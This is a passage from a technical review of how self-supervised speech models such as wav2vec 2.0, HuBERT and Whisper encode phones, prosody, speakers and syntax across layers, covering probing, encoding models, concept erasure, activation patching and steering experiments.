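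Wav2vec 2.0's changing targets may be a further cause. The model learns them during training, while HuBERT's stay fixed within a round. Huo and Dunbar suggest that changing targets could make learning harder, but their experiment doesn't test this because their contrastive models used fixed labels. They also trained only Base-sized models and measured only phones, words and speakers, so the loss might still matter for other properties or larger models.

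### Six models trained on Dutch

De Heer Kloots and colleagues repeated the comparison in April 2026 with another language, more kinds of linguistic structure and two random seeds for each design. They trained wav2vec 2.0, first-round HuBERT and second-round HuBERT on 831 hours of Dutch. Most of the Dutch data came from a corpus that includes conversations, interviews and news broadcasts as well as read speech, whereas LibriSpeech contains only read speech.

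They examined nine levels of structure: acoustics, phones, syllable types (such as consonant-vowel), individual syllables, word forms, homophones, word meaning, parts of speech and the grammatical links between words. They used RSA for acoustics and meaning, and for most of the other levels they measured how well items of the same category cluster. The homophone test checks whether a model separates words that sound the same, such as *brigade* and its plural *brigaden*. A model can do this only by using context or slight differences in pronunciation.

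All the test recordings came from one man who reads audiobooks, so differences between voices can't distort the results, but the results might not hold for other voices or for conversation. The speech-trained models represented all nine levels better than the baseline, a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of environmental sounds.

After 100,000 steps, wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT showed similar patterns across layers. Scores for acoustics, phones and syllables peaked one after another in the earlier layers, most scores for words and grammar peaked at layer 7, and scores dropped in the final layers. In second-round HuBERT, scores for phones, syllables and word forms stayed high through the last layer, while those for meaning and grammar peaked earlier and then declined. Deeper layers are therefore not always more abstract, because training on refined labels can make word meaning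 peak in an earlier layer than phones. The second seed of each design gave very similar curves.

Second-round HuBERT also did better than its first-round teacher at every level except acoustics. The improvement in grammar is surprising because the training labels came from layer 6 of the first-round model, which represented parts of speech and grammatical links no better than the model trained on environmental sounds did. Labels that contain mainly phone and syllable information can apparently still teach a model more about grammar, perhaps because grammar helps to predict hidden speech.

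The order of learning also changed. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, the acoustic scores levelled off first, then those for phones, syllables and words, and finally those for grammar. In second-round HuBERT, these scores developed more in parallel. Training wav2vec 2.0 for another 100,000 steps barely changed its best scores, except those for grammatical links, so total training time again probably doesn't explain the differences.

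### Phones and prosody across checkpoints

Tanibata and colleagues (2026) tracked information about phones and prosody throughout pre-training. They saved checkpoints of HuBERT-Base and wav2vec 2.0-Base from 100 to 650,000 updates and trained a small nonlinear probe on every layer of each checkpoint. HuBERT's first stage lasted 250,000 updates, and its second restarted from random weights and lasted 400,000.

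At the start of pre-training, phones were easiest to decode from layer 1. By the end of the first stage, the best layer was 5. After the same number of updates in the second stage, it was 9, and it stayed there until the end. The best layers were the same with a linear probe, so the shift doesn't depend on the nonlinear probe's extra power.

The number 5 is uncertain because that layer scored highest by less than 0.002 in a single training run. Averages over groups of layers give firmer evidence. From the end of the first stage to the end of the second, macro-F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in layers 10 to 12 but only from 0.67 to 0.68 in layers 1 to 3. Training therefore did not make phones clearer by the same amount in every layer.

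The best layers at the end of training show how much the answer depends on the property:

| Property | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute pitch, in hertz | 1 | 1 |
| Pitch above or below the speaker's median | 7 | 5 |
| Phone boundaries | 4 | 1 |
| Word stress | 7 | 8 |
| Phone identity | 9 | 7–8 |

Absolute pitch was best decoded from layer 1 at every checkpoint of both models, with an R² of about 0.9 at the final checkpoint. In HuBERT's layer 8, R² fell to about 0.69. F1 scores for pitch relative to the speaker's own range, however, were between 0.80 and 0.86 in all 12 layers. The middle layers may be replacing the raw pitch value with something closer to "high for this speaker". The stress result is the weakest because it comes from less than five minutes of speech by ten people.

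Comparing HuBERT's training stages isolates the effect of the labels, because the architecture, loss, recordings and number of updates are the same. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differ in loss, targets, number of stages and batch size. Tanibata and colleagues had to give wav2vec 2.0 almost four times as much audio per update to keep its training stable. Because of these differences, wav2vec 2.0's higher final score for phones can't be attributed to its contrastive loss, and the researchers use the model only as an example of training without a second stage.

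Even after equal numbers of updates, HuBERT's two stages differ in learning rate. In the standard recipe, the rate falls to zero by the end of each stage. The first stage ends after 250,000 updates, but at that point the second has 150,000 left and its learning rate is about 40% of the maximum. Huo and Dunbar's models avoid this difference because all four completed the same schedule. The two studies agree despite using different measures, so the learning rate is an unlikely cause of the shift.

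### Identical starting weights

The two models in the best-matched comparison differ much less. *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of S-JEPA, a model that predicts a probability for each of 100 clusters instead of a single cluster number. In the original version, a frame's target might be 70% cluster 12, 20% cluster 40 and 10% cluster 3. In the altered version, cluster 12 keeps its 70%, but the 20% and the 10% go to randomly chosen clusters. For each of three seeds, the two versions had the same starting weights, order of recordings and hidden frames.

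Across the three seeds, linear probes identified phones more accurately in the models with the original targets, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points. The direction is consistent, so even the less likely clusters in a target seem to affect what a model learns about phones. But the second seed alone would have suggested almost no effect, even though its two models differed only in their targets. Single-run comparisons of less closely matched models need at least as much caution. The models of He and colleagues had six layers and were trained on only 20 hours of speech. The results were averaged over the top three layers, so they don't show whether the targets also changed which layer peaked.

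### What a layer number refers to

In the second-round HuBERT that Tanibata and colleagues trained, layer 9 scored best for phones, though layers 7 to 10 scored nearly the same. The best layer was 5 in the first round and 7 or 8 in their wav2vec 2.0. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda's probes scored best on layers 7 and 8 of the released HuBERT, which has the same design and the same two rounds of training. A layer number should therefore be reported with the exact model, training round, checkpoint and probe, and preferably with the scores for every layer, so that readers can see whether the peak is sharp.

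Absolute pitch was easiest to decode near the bottom of the network in every model that Chiu and colleagues tested and in both of Tanibata and colleagues' models. The best layer for decoding phones depends much more on what the model learned to predict.

Layer numbers don't transfer reliably between models, even when the models have the same number of layers. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses probes to choose layers for detecting synthetic speech. The same procedure selected different layers in XLS-R, XLSR-53 and WavLM-Large, which all have 24 layers of the same width. In WavLM-Large, accuracy was 77% to 78% in the middle layers and 69% to 70% in the late ones, while XLS-R did well at both depths. Reusing XLS-R's layer numbers for WavLM-Large would probably produce a worse detector.

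## Correlated properties and their share of a representation

A probe tests one property at a time, which causes two problems. The first is that the probe may be detecting a different property that is correlated with the one it was trained to predict. Many English words nearly always belong to the same grammatical category, so a probe could predict the category fairly well from a layer that held only word identity. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen and colleagues found that a linear probe on fastText's fixed word vectors alone predicted a word's part of speech with 62.8% accuracy and its grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence with 41.7%.

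The second problem is that scores for different properties have no common scale. In wav2vec 2.0-Base, Shen and colleagues' best scores are 94.5% for speakers, at layer 12, and 70.3% for phones, at layer 9. At layer 6, the phone score is higher, at 69.8% compared with 45.7% for speakers. Correcting each score for its majority baseline would make the comparison fairer but still wouldn't measure how much of the layer each property accounts for.

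### A comparison with the words alone

One way to address the first problem is to give the same probe a description of the words instead of the model's vectors and see how well it does. In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) averaged the model's vectors for each recording and used ridge regression to predict the depth of the sentence's syntax tree, which measures how deeply its phrases are nested. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, and words such as "because" often introduce a nested clause. The researchers therefore ran the same regression on the number of words, and on a bag of words, which records the words in the sentence but not their order.

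Tree depth was easiest to predict from the middle to deep layers of the speech models. In the middle layers, the vectors combined with the word count predicted it better than the bag of words did. From this comparison, *Wave to Syntax* concludes that most of the syntactic information in speech models is entangled with information about words. A second test compared the shapes of whole trees with the words removed. On this test, the middle layers came close to BERT, and a large wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned for speech recognition did best of the speech models.

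That conclusion is based on comparing two separate scores, which can hide what a layer adds to a bag of words. If the two score equally, the layer might hold the same information about words as the bag of words, or it might hold less of that information and some about grammar.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe the baseline and the representation together:

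gain = score[B, R] − score[B, 0]

Here B is the baseline, such as a word embedding, R is the layer's vector, and the zeros replace the missing vector. Suppose the word alone determines the part of speech in 90% of cases, and a layer holds only the information needed for the other 10%. A probe on the layer alone might score 30%, which is 60 points below a probe on the word alone. A probe on both would score 100%, so the layer adds 10 points.

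Hewitt and colleagues tested this on ELMo, a text model. Hewitt and Liang had suggested that the first layer's better part-of-speech scores came partly from word identity. In the ordinary comparison, the first layer's advantage over the word embeddings was 0.20 bits and the second layer's was 0.16. With conditional probing, the advantages were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the difference between the layers halved. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer text model, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers under the ordinary comparison, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word embeddings had faded. The two methods gave the same trends for named entities and sentiment.

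A speech researcher could use a word embedding or the current phone as the baseline, but this controls only for the information that the baseline captures. If the embedding leaves out part of a word's identity, the probe can get the missing part from the layer, and the result will overstate how much grammar the layer encodes.

### Partial correlation and subtraction

Partial correlation applies the same idea to numerical quantities. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out the calculation. To correlate s with x while controlling for Z, a researcher predicts both from Z by linear regression and correlates what is left over:

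r(s) = s − prediction of s from Z
r(x) = x − prediction of x from Z
partial correlation = corr[r(s), r(x)]

For example, tree depth and an activation in a layer might correlate only because both increase with sentence length. The correlation would disappear once the regressions removed the effect of length.

Chrupała and colleagues used a close relative of this measure to check that their phone result for the captioning model didn't come from similar pictures. It is the share of the remaining error that a new variable removes:

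partial R² = (error with Z − error with Z and X) / error with Z

If the pictures alone leave a squared error of 80, and adding the network's activations reduces it to 60, the partial R² is 20/80, or 25%.

Huo and Dunbar controlled for phones on one side only, by subtracting the predictable effect of phones from each vector before probing for words. Their checks show that this subtraction can fail. In most transformer layers, a new phone probe still identified 26% to 36% of phones, compared with 11.6% for always guessing the most common one. In layer 11 of wav2vec 2.0, it identified 60%. In HuBERT's last convolutional layer, phone accuracy rose from 46% to 78% after the subtraction. This is probably because the method uses each frame's true phone label to decide what to subtract, so an imperfect subtraction can add information about the label to the vector. The layers where word accuracy peaked,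 which matter most for their conclusion, were among those where the subtraction worked best.

### Predicting the activations

These methods all control for a chosen confound, but they don't measure several properties on one scale. Shen and colleagues try to do both with an encoding probe, which predicts activations from properties, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does. Neuroscientists have long used the same approach to predict brain activity from descriptions of what a person hears.

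Shen and colleagues took up to 15 non-silent frames from each recording in a 100-hour part of LibriSpeech, about 230,000 frames in all. They described every frame with five sets of features:

- Acoustics: 25 measurements of the sound around the frame, including pitch, loudness and resonances of the vocal tract.
- Phonetics: the probability of each phone at that moment, as estimated by a separate program.
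- Speaker: one column per speaker, with a 1 for the person talking and 0 for everyone else.
- Syntax: the word's part of speech and grammatical relation, its depth in the tree, the depth of the whole tree, its position in the sentence and the number of words.
- Lexicon: the word's fastText vector.

For each layer, they fitted a ridge regression from the features F to the activations H. It finds the table of weights W that minimises

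‖H − FW‖² + α‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights, and cross-validation sets its strength, α. They then measured the unexplained variance, 1 − R², on held-out frames. They removed one set of features, refitted the regression and took the rise in unexplained variance as that set's contribution.

A made-up layer shows how this differs from decoding. Suppose each frame has a vector of two numbers. The first is +7 for vowels and −7 for consonants, and the second is +1 for one speaker and −1 for another. All four combinations of sound type and speaker are equally common. An ordinary probe identifies both the speaker and the type of sound without error. But the first number has a variance of 49 and the second a variance of 1. An encoding probe with both properties explains all the variance. It leaves 1/50 of the variance, or 2%, unexplained without the speaker, and 98% without the type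 of sound.

When properties overlap, removing one set measures only what the other sets can't replace. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, give the formulas for two sets A and B:

unique to A = R²(A and B) − R²(B)
shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B)

If words explain 30% of a layer's variance on their own, grammar explains 20%, and the two together explain 35%, then 15% is unique to words, 5% is unique to grammar, and 15% is shared. A property with a small unique contribution may therefore still share a lot of variance with another property.

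### Speakers and phones in three versions of wav2vec 2.0

In wav2vec 2.0-Base, both before and after fine-tuning for speech recognition, removing either acoustics or phonetics raised the unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did. Speaker identity contributed even less after fine-tuning, which is consistent with the drop in probes' accuracy at identifying speakers. In the upper layers of the fine-tuned model, phonetics contributed more than before and acoustics less.

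From about layer 7 upwards, the version fine-tuned to identify speakers looked completely different. Removing the acoustic or phonetic features from the regression made almost no difference in those layers. With all the features, the regression explained most of the variance in layers 9 to 12, but without speaker identity it explained almost none. A decoding probe could still identify phones in the top layers with accuracy well above the majority baseline. These layers therefore resemble the made-up example, with the speaker corresponding to the large number and the phone to the small one.

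This result may depend on the recordings. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the speaker model on the same 100-hour part of LibriSpeech from which they took the frames, so the model had learned to separate these same speakers. They also tested a public version trained to identify speakers on VoxCeleb, and its curves looked much like the pre-trained model's. They suggest that this happened because LibriSpeech differs too much from VoxCeleb or because the fine-tuning procedure was different. The public version comes from the SUPERB benchmark, which normally freezes the pre-trained model and trains only a small network on its outputs. If that happened here, its layers would be the same as the pre-trained model's, and the comparison could not show how speaker training changes them.

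### Grammar beyond words

Shen and colleagues return to the question in *Wave to Syntax*, using the same method. In BERT, wav2vec 2.0-Base and the version of wav2vec 2.0-Base fine-tuned for speech recognition, removing the word vectors always raised the unexplained variance more than removing syntax did. But removing syntax while keeping the word vectors also raised it in all three models. Both effects were larger in BERT than in the speech models, and fine-tuning increased both in wav2vec 2.0. Shen and colleagues conclude that correlations with words can't fully explain why probes can decode syntax.

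The evidence that the extra contribution comes from grammar is weaker. The syntax features include the number of words and the word's position, so a model that encodes a frame's position in the recording would seem to encode syntax. The 2023 study treated the number of words as a confound. Also, a 100-number fastText vector describes a word incompletely, and part-of-speech labels may supply some of what it misses. Removing the tree and part-of-speech features while keeping position and length would be a stricter test.

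### Limits of the encoding probe

The size of a feature set affects its contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic set, the vectors kept only about 57% of their contribution. With ten numbers, they kept about 29%. The researchers therefore advise caution in ranking different feature sets and put more trust in comparisons of one set across models. But size is unlikely to explain why phones contribute more than speakers, since the speaker set has several times as many columns.

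Removing a set also makes the regression smaller, which could raise the error by itself. Shuffling the set's values among the frames, which keeps the regression the same size, gave nearly the same results as deleting them. Differences between random samples of frames were also tiny.

How the features represent a property matters too. Phone probabilities explained more of the activations than a single phone label per frame did, probably because they also describe sounds that fall between two phones. Ridge regression adds a further choice, as one penalty may suit some feature sets better than others. Shimizu and colleagues, who predicted activity recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine people listening to a podcast, gave each set its own penalty:

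‖y − Σ XᵢWᵢ‖² + Σ αᵢ‖Wᵢ‖²

The same adjustment would work for a speech model's activations.

Shen and colleagues also note that a linear regression misses nonlinear relationships and that properties outside the five sets can affect the results. The shares also depend on which speakers are in the recordings. If only one person were recorded, speaker identity would explain none of the variance in any model. Because LibriSpeech's volunteers record themselves, the regression's column for a speaker can also capture the effects of that person's microphone and room.

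### Nearly perpendicular directions

One vector can hold both speaker and phone information because models encode them in largely separate directions. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) studied three recurrent models trained to predict upcoming frames. They averaged the vectors for each of 40 speakers and found the directions in which those averages varied most, then did the same for 39 phones. In the largest model, they compared each of the top 20 speaker directions with the phone direction closest to it. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.13 and the highest was 0.26.

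Suppose a frame's vector is h = p + s, where p depends on the phone and s on the speaker. A phone probe multiplies h by a set of weights w. If w lies among the phone directions and s is perpendicular to them, then w · s = 0, so

w · h = w · p + w · s = w · p

The speaker has no effect on the phone probe's output, and the phone need not affect a speaker probe's output. A linear probe can also separate properties whose directions aren't perpendicular, but perpendicular directions let a researcher delete one property without damaging the other. When Liu and colleagues removed all 40 speaker directions, the error in identifying speakers rose from 0.45% to 82.30%, while the phone error rose only from 25.18% to 25.37%.

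Their results also show that how accurately a probe decodes a property need not match how much of the variance that property accounts for. They averaged the vectors for every combination of speaker and phone and looked at the 13 directions in which these averages varied most. Ten matched only phone directions, two matched both phone and speaker directions, and one matched only a speaker direction. Yet the speaker probe made far fewer errors than the phone probe.

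Later studies extended the finding to transformers. Mohamed and colleagues removed the speaker directions one by one and measured how much of the variation between phones remained. More remained in all six trained models than in untrained ones, although an untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its final layers. Within each trained model, layers that kept more of this variation tended to have better phone accuracy. Gubian and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for phones, tones and speakers in wav2vec 2.0 models trained on four languages. They suspect that models separate properties that vary independently in speech. Tones and phones were closest to perpendicular in Mandarin, where they are most independent, and furthest from perpendicular in Thai, but this is weak support for the explanation because the comparison covers only three tonal languages.

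Even when two properties have perpendicular directions, those directions may miss some of the information about each property. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, tested whether a property's directions hold all the linearly decodable information about it. In layer 11 of HuBERT, the best methods found phone directions that did this well. But speaker directions estimated from 40 people missed much of what distinguished 40 other voices, and a probe could still find that information elsewhere in the vector. Using 1,172 speakers helped only a little unless the researchers also allowed many more directions. Deleting 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions as speaker directions did little harm to phone accuracy, but the researchers conclude that removing all linear speaker information would inevitably affect phones.

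### Whether a small share means a small role

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this in networks where they knew what each property was for. They trained a small network on lists of 32 ones and zeros to output the value of one entry and whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. The network answered both perfectly on new lists, and it used its last hidden layer in the same way for both. But the easy property (the single entry) explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one (odd or even) only about 5%, according to the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*.

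The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard property first, so part of it came from the order of learning. The rest arose because a network can compute the hard property in several ways, which spreads it over intermediate patterns that a regression on the final answer misses. Accounting for both effects eliminated the gap. Similar biases appeared in transformers, though some combinations of task and training method weakened or reversed them. Grammar is presumably harder for a speech model to compute than loudness, so grammar's small share could partly reflect this bias.

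A few dimensions can also account for much of the total variance. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found dimensions with unusually large average values in XLSR-53, and in text models such dimensions also vary much more than the rest. If one of 768 dimensions has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1, that dimension makes up 100/867 of the total, or 11.5%. A property encoded only in that dimension would seem important even if the next layer gave the dimension almost no weight. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance would remove this effect, so results with and without rescaling are worth comparing.

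In WavLM-Large, a minor dimension can have a large effect on pitch. *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) splits the vectors from layer 6 into a part that changes over time and a part that stays fixed for each speaker. When the dimensions of the changing part were ordered by how much they vary, pitch was most closely tied to the twelfth, with an R² of only 0.375. Yet shifting this dimension and turning the vectors back into sound varied the average pitch between 100 and 300 hertz, compared with 100 to 250 for the fixed dimension most closely tied to pitch. A separately trained synthesiser produced the sound, so it is still unknown whether WavLM's own later layers rely on the twelfth dimension as heavily.

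## Interventions that test whether a model uses what a probe reads

A probe can show that a property is decodable, but the property may not affect the model's output. The model may have learned to encode it during pre-training because it helped predict masked frames, and fine-tuning may never have removed it. Information can also pass through several layers that don't use it.

Whisper large-v3 sometimes writes fluent text for recordings that contain no speech. For *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) collected 400 speech recordings and 400 recordings of noise and other sounds, concentrating on sounds that Whisper had transcribed as words. A linear probe on the decoder's final token separated the two groups perfectly in layers 10 to 28. The decoder's vectors therefore distinguished speech from noise, even though the decoder wrote words for both. But the probe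 may partly have detected what invented text looks like, because the final token comes after that text.

The same study found a smaller gap for gender. A probe on layer 25 of Whisper's encoder identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy, but when asked, Qwen2-Audio answered correctly only 87.8% of the time. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two models' encoders, since Qwen2-Audio's developers retrained theirs. Glazer and colleagues treat the encoders as identical.

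### Erasing, swapping and adding

There are three common ways to change a model's activations and see whether its output changes. The first is to erase a property. The simplest form of erasure removes a single direction w from a layer's vector h:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), and a probe with weights w now gives every frame the same score. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction. Amnesic probing, a method from research on text models, therefore trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until new probes do no better than guessing the most common class. The model then runs its remaining layers on the altered vectors. To check that any effect comes from removing the property and not just from removing directions, researchers compare it with the effect of removing the same number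 of random directions.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs only one step. It finds the smallest linear adjustment that prevents linear probes from predicting the property. For a property with two classes, the formula is

h′ = h − δ [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference between the average vectors of the two classes, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the dimensions vary together. After the adjustment, both classes have the same average vector, so a linear probe trained with a standard loss can do no better than giving every example the same prediction, though a nonlinear probe may still distinguish the classes.

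The second test swaps activations between two recordings that differ in one respect. A researcher runs the model on recording A and saves the activation of one component C, such as a layer. The researcher then runs the model on recording B and replaces the same component's activation:

a_C(B) ← a_C(A)

If the output for B moves towards the output for A, the component carries information that affects the output. This method is usually called activation patching. Glazer and colleagues use a graded version, (1 − α)a_C(B) + αa_C(A), with white noise as recording A. This disrupts the component to see what depends on it, without inserting any particular property.

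The third test, steering, adds a direction v:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. The direction is often the average vector for one class minus the average for another, but it can also be a probe's weights. Erasure tests whether the output depends on a property, whereas steering tests whether changing the property is enough to change the output.

### Erasing text from speech language models

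Language models that accept speech might first produce something like a transcript internally. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested this by applying LEACE to two such models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Billa erased directions at nine layers at once so that the models couldn't recover information erased at one layer from another. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three tasks: naming the topic of a news story, judging whether a film review is positive, and recognising emotion in dialogue from a television series.

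| Directions erased | Ultravox: topic | Review | Emotion | Qwen2-Audio: topic | Review | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 86.1 | 40.8 | 80.6 | 83.0 | 43.5 |
| 159 that predict the first word | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 159 at random | 78.9 | 84.6 | 18.9 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 19.1 |
| 2 that predict pitch and energy | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.7 | 75.1 | 79.1 | 25.5 |

Billa concludes that the models need their internal text representations. The contrast with random directions supports this, but losing the transcript would not by itself explain an accuracy of zero. Reviews are either positive or negative, so a model that was guessing would still score about 50%. The models must have stopped giving usable answers. The erasure also applied while they were generating text, so it may have removed directions that a language model needs for any text, spoken or written. Repeating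 the test with written questions would show how much of the drop in accuracy is specific to speech.

Erasing the two directions for pitch and energy also had side effects. It hurt Ultravox's judgement of reviews far more than erasing 159 random directions did, although the words of a review should be enough to judge it. In Qwen2-Audio, it made the transcript harder to decode, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model uses pitch. The emotion scores are especially hard to interpret, since erasing random directions more than halved them in both models.

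The result also depends on which labels are used to find the directions to erase. When Billa erased directions that predict the character at each frame, Ultravox's accuracy on reviews fell only to 63.8%. Erasing directions that predict how often each letter occurs in the recording lowered it to 19.4%. In Qwen2-Audio, erasing the character directions had the larger effect, lowering accuracy to 0.0%, compared with 35.5% for letter counts. Ultravox's early layers contain almost no text that a probe can decode frame by frame, so erasing the character directions removed little. From that test alone, a researcher could wrongly conclude that Ultravox depends much less on text than Qwen2-Audio does.

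### How a following consonant changes a transcript

Swaps can locate an effect more precisely. English speakers often pronounce "clean pan" as "cleam pan" because they close their lips early for the p, which linguists call place assimilation. Listeners usually compensate for the change and understand "clean". *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) tests whether wav2vec 2.0-Base also compensates after fine-tuning on 960 hours of transcribed speech.

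Their first 144 recordings came from an experiment with human listeners. A third had a changed consonant that the following word could have caused ("cleam pan"), a third had one that it could not have caused ("cleam spoon"), and a third had no change ("clean fork"). The model restored the intended consonant more often in phrases like "cleam pan", but it also did so in about 40% of phrases like "cleam spoon", possibly because "cleam" isn't a word.

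Pouw and colleagues therefore recorded sentences in which both readings are words. In "a quick rum picks you up", the speaker could have meant "run", but in "a quick rum does you good", the next sound gives no reason to think so. The model restored the n much less often in these sentences, though still more often before "picks" than before "does". An earlier sentence about starting the day with a burst of activity did not affect the model, although it had influenced people in the original experiment.

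The researchers then trained linear probes on TIMIT to distinguish pairs of consonants, such as n and m, and applied them to the altered sounds. When the model wrote "clean", the probes favoured m in the early and middle layers and n in the later ones. When it wrote "cleam", they favoured m throughout. The pre-trained version gave similar results except in the final layers, where the curves for the different conditions converged instead of diverging as they did in the fine-tuned version. Pouw and colleagues attribute this difference to the pre-trained model behaving like an autoencoder, while the fine-tuned model has to choose between letters.

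The model transcribed "thim packet" as "thin packet" but left "thim leaflet" unchanged. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which move information between frames, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each frame separately. To find where the shift comes from, the researchers ran the "leaflet" recording repeatedly, each time replacing the output of one head or MLP with its output from the "packet" recording.

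In layers 1 to 5, replacing an MLP's output around the l of "leaflet" made the model write n instead of m. Replacing a single frame wasn't enough, and replacing the whole word had no stronger effect than replacing the l. From layer 6 upwards, replacing an MLP's output worked only inside "thim", so information about the next consonant had apparently reached the frames of the altered consonant by then. Two attention heads, in layers 4 and 5, seem to have moved it there. Replacing their output at "thim" changed the letter, and so did replacing only the part of it that came from the frames around the l.

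Several other pairs showed the same pattern for MLPs, but the important heads varied. The swaps are good evidence that the next consonant affects the transcript, but weaker evidence that the model uses the direction the n–m probe found, because each swap replaced a component's entire output at those frames. Erasing only that direction would test whether the model uses it.

### Injecting prosody into audio language models

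In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged used swaps and steering to study prosodic information that audio language models encode but often fail to express in their answers. To measure how much the audio contributes, they compared three inputs: the transcript alone, the audio, and the transcript with a written description of the prosody.

share recovered = (audio − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

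Each term is a recall score. If recall is 20% with the transcript, 80% with the note and 50% with the audio, the audio recovers half of the possible improvement.

On telling questions from statements, the audio recovered 30% to 36% in three models and nothing in DeSTA2.5-Audio. That model answered "statement" for every clip unless a note gave the answer, even though a linear probe on one of its late layers separated questions from statements perfectly. On emotion, Audio Flamingo 3 recovered 92% on one corpus and 43% on another.

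Peng and Nuchged used a logit lens to choose the layer for their intervention. A logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an earlier layer's vector to see which words that vector makes most likely. They picked the layer where this best separated the two categories. At the position just before the answer, they added the average vector for one category minus the average for the other. The answer shifted in the predicted direction in all 18 combinations of model and contrast they tested.

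Adding the direction at a strength of 1 raised the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers, by between 0.29 and 3.20. An increase of 1 multiplies that ratio by about 2.7. The smallest increase was for questions and statements in DeSTA2.5-Audio, which fits that model's failure to use the distinction. However, the directions differ in length between models, so the sizes of the shifts aren't strictly comparable.

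Swaps between real recordings of opposite categories had similar effects. On one emotion corpus, all 16 shifts had the predicted sign, ranging from 0.4 to 0.6 in Phi-4-multimodal and from 3.3 to 5.2 in Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio.

These results show that the late vectors can influence the answer, but injecting the direction didn't simply restore the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the injection raised recall for angry speech from 36.6% to 100%, but a model that always answered "angry" would also reach 100%. In some tests, strong injections caused wrong answers on clips from the other category. Peng and Nuchged therefore describe the effect as a bias towards one answer.

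The choice of layer also matters, because a logit lens works best where the vector already resembles the answer word. A direction injected there may represent the word "angry" more than the angry tone of voice. For emotion in DeSTA2.5-Audio, the best layer was the last of 32, where little processing remains before the output. Injecting the same direction while asking a different question about the speaker's mood would help show which of the two it represents.

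### A large probe shift and a direction that matters

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* tests whether steering can reduce differences in WER between groups of speakers. The steering adds a direction to every frame at one encoder layer, to move the vectors of a group with a higher WER towards those of a group with a lower WER. The models are Whisper-medium and the large versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Probes distinguished male from female speakers in all three, with macro-F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.94.

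In wav2vec 2.0, steering men's recordings at layer 4 raised the share that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8.09% to 99.87%. WER rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%, a change small enough to be chance. Part of the probe shift is a matter of arithmetic. If the added direction is a probe's own weights w, then

w · (h + αw) = w · h + α(w · w)

so a large enough α changes that probe's answer whatever the rest of the model does. The next layer has its own probe, but because each layer adds its result to its input, much of the added vector carries over. By the final layer of wav2vec 2.0, the effect had almost disappeared, with 39.67% of the recordings classified as female without steering and 40.56% with it.

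A lasting shift didn't reduce WER much either. In Whisper, the probe still classified 96.53% of men's recordings as female at the final encoder layer, but WER fell by only 0.24 percentage points. Of 22 configurations chosen for closer testing, nine reduced WER with a 95% interval that excluded zero, and none reduced it by as much as 0.7 points. The largest reduction was 0.68 points, for Spanish speakers in HuBERT, where the gap to English speakers was 8.66 points. That result came from only 36 recordings, and the probe shift, from 2.78% to 47.22%, was much smaller than in the other examples.

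Probe accuracy was also an unreliable guide to where steering would help. For gender in Whisper, the best probe was at layer 9 and the most effective steering was at layer 23, and probe accuracy and steering effectiveness were almost uncorrelated across layers. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64. The 22 configurations came from a larger search, and the study did not systematically compare them with random directions, so even the small gains may be overestimates.

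In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, the direction came from speaker labels. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* that a direction that comes from a change in the output can have a much larger effect. They studied recognisers that reproduce mistakes in a benchmark's reference transcripts. In VoxPopuli, a corpus of European Parliament speeches, the transcripts often omit an audible "thank you, Mr President". The six models with the lowest WER on this benchmark also reproduced the most reference errors (18% to 30%). Models with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

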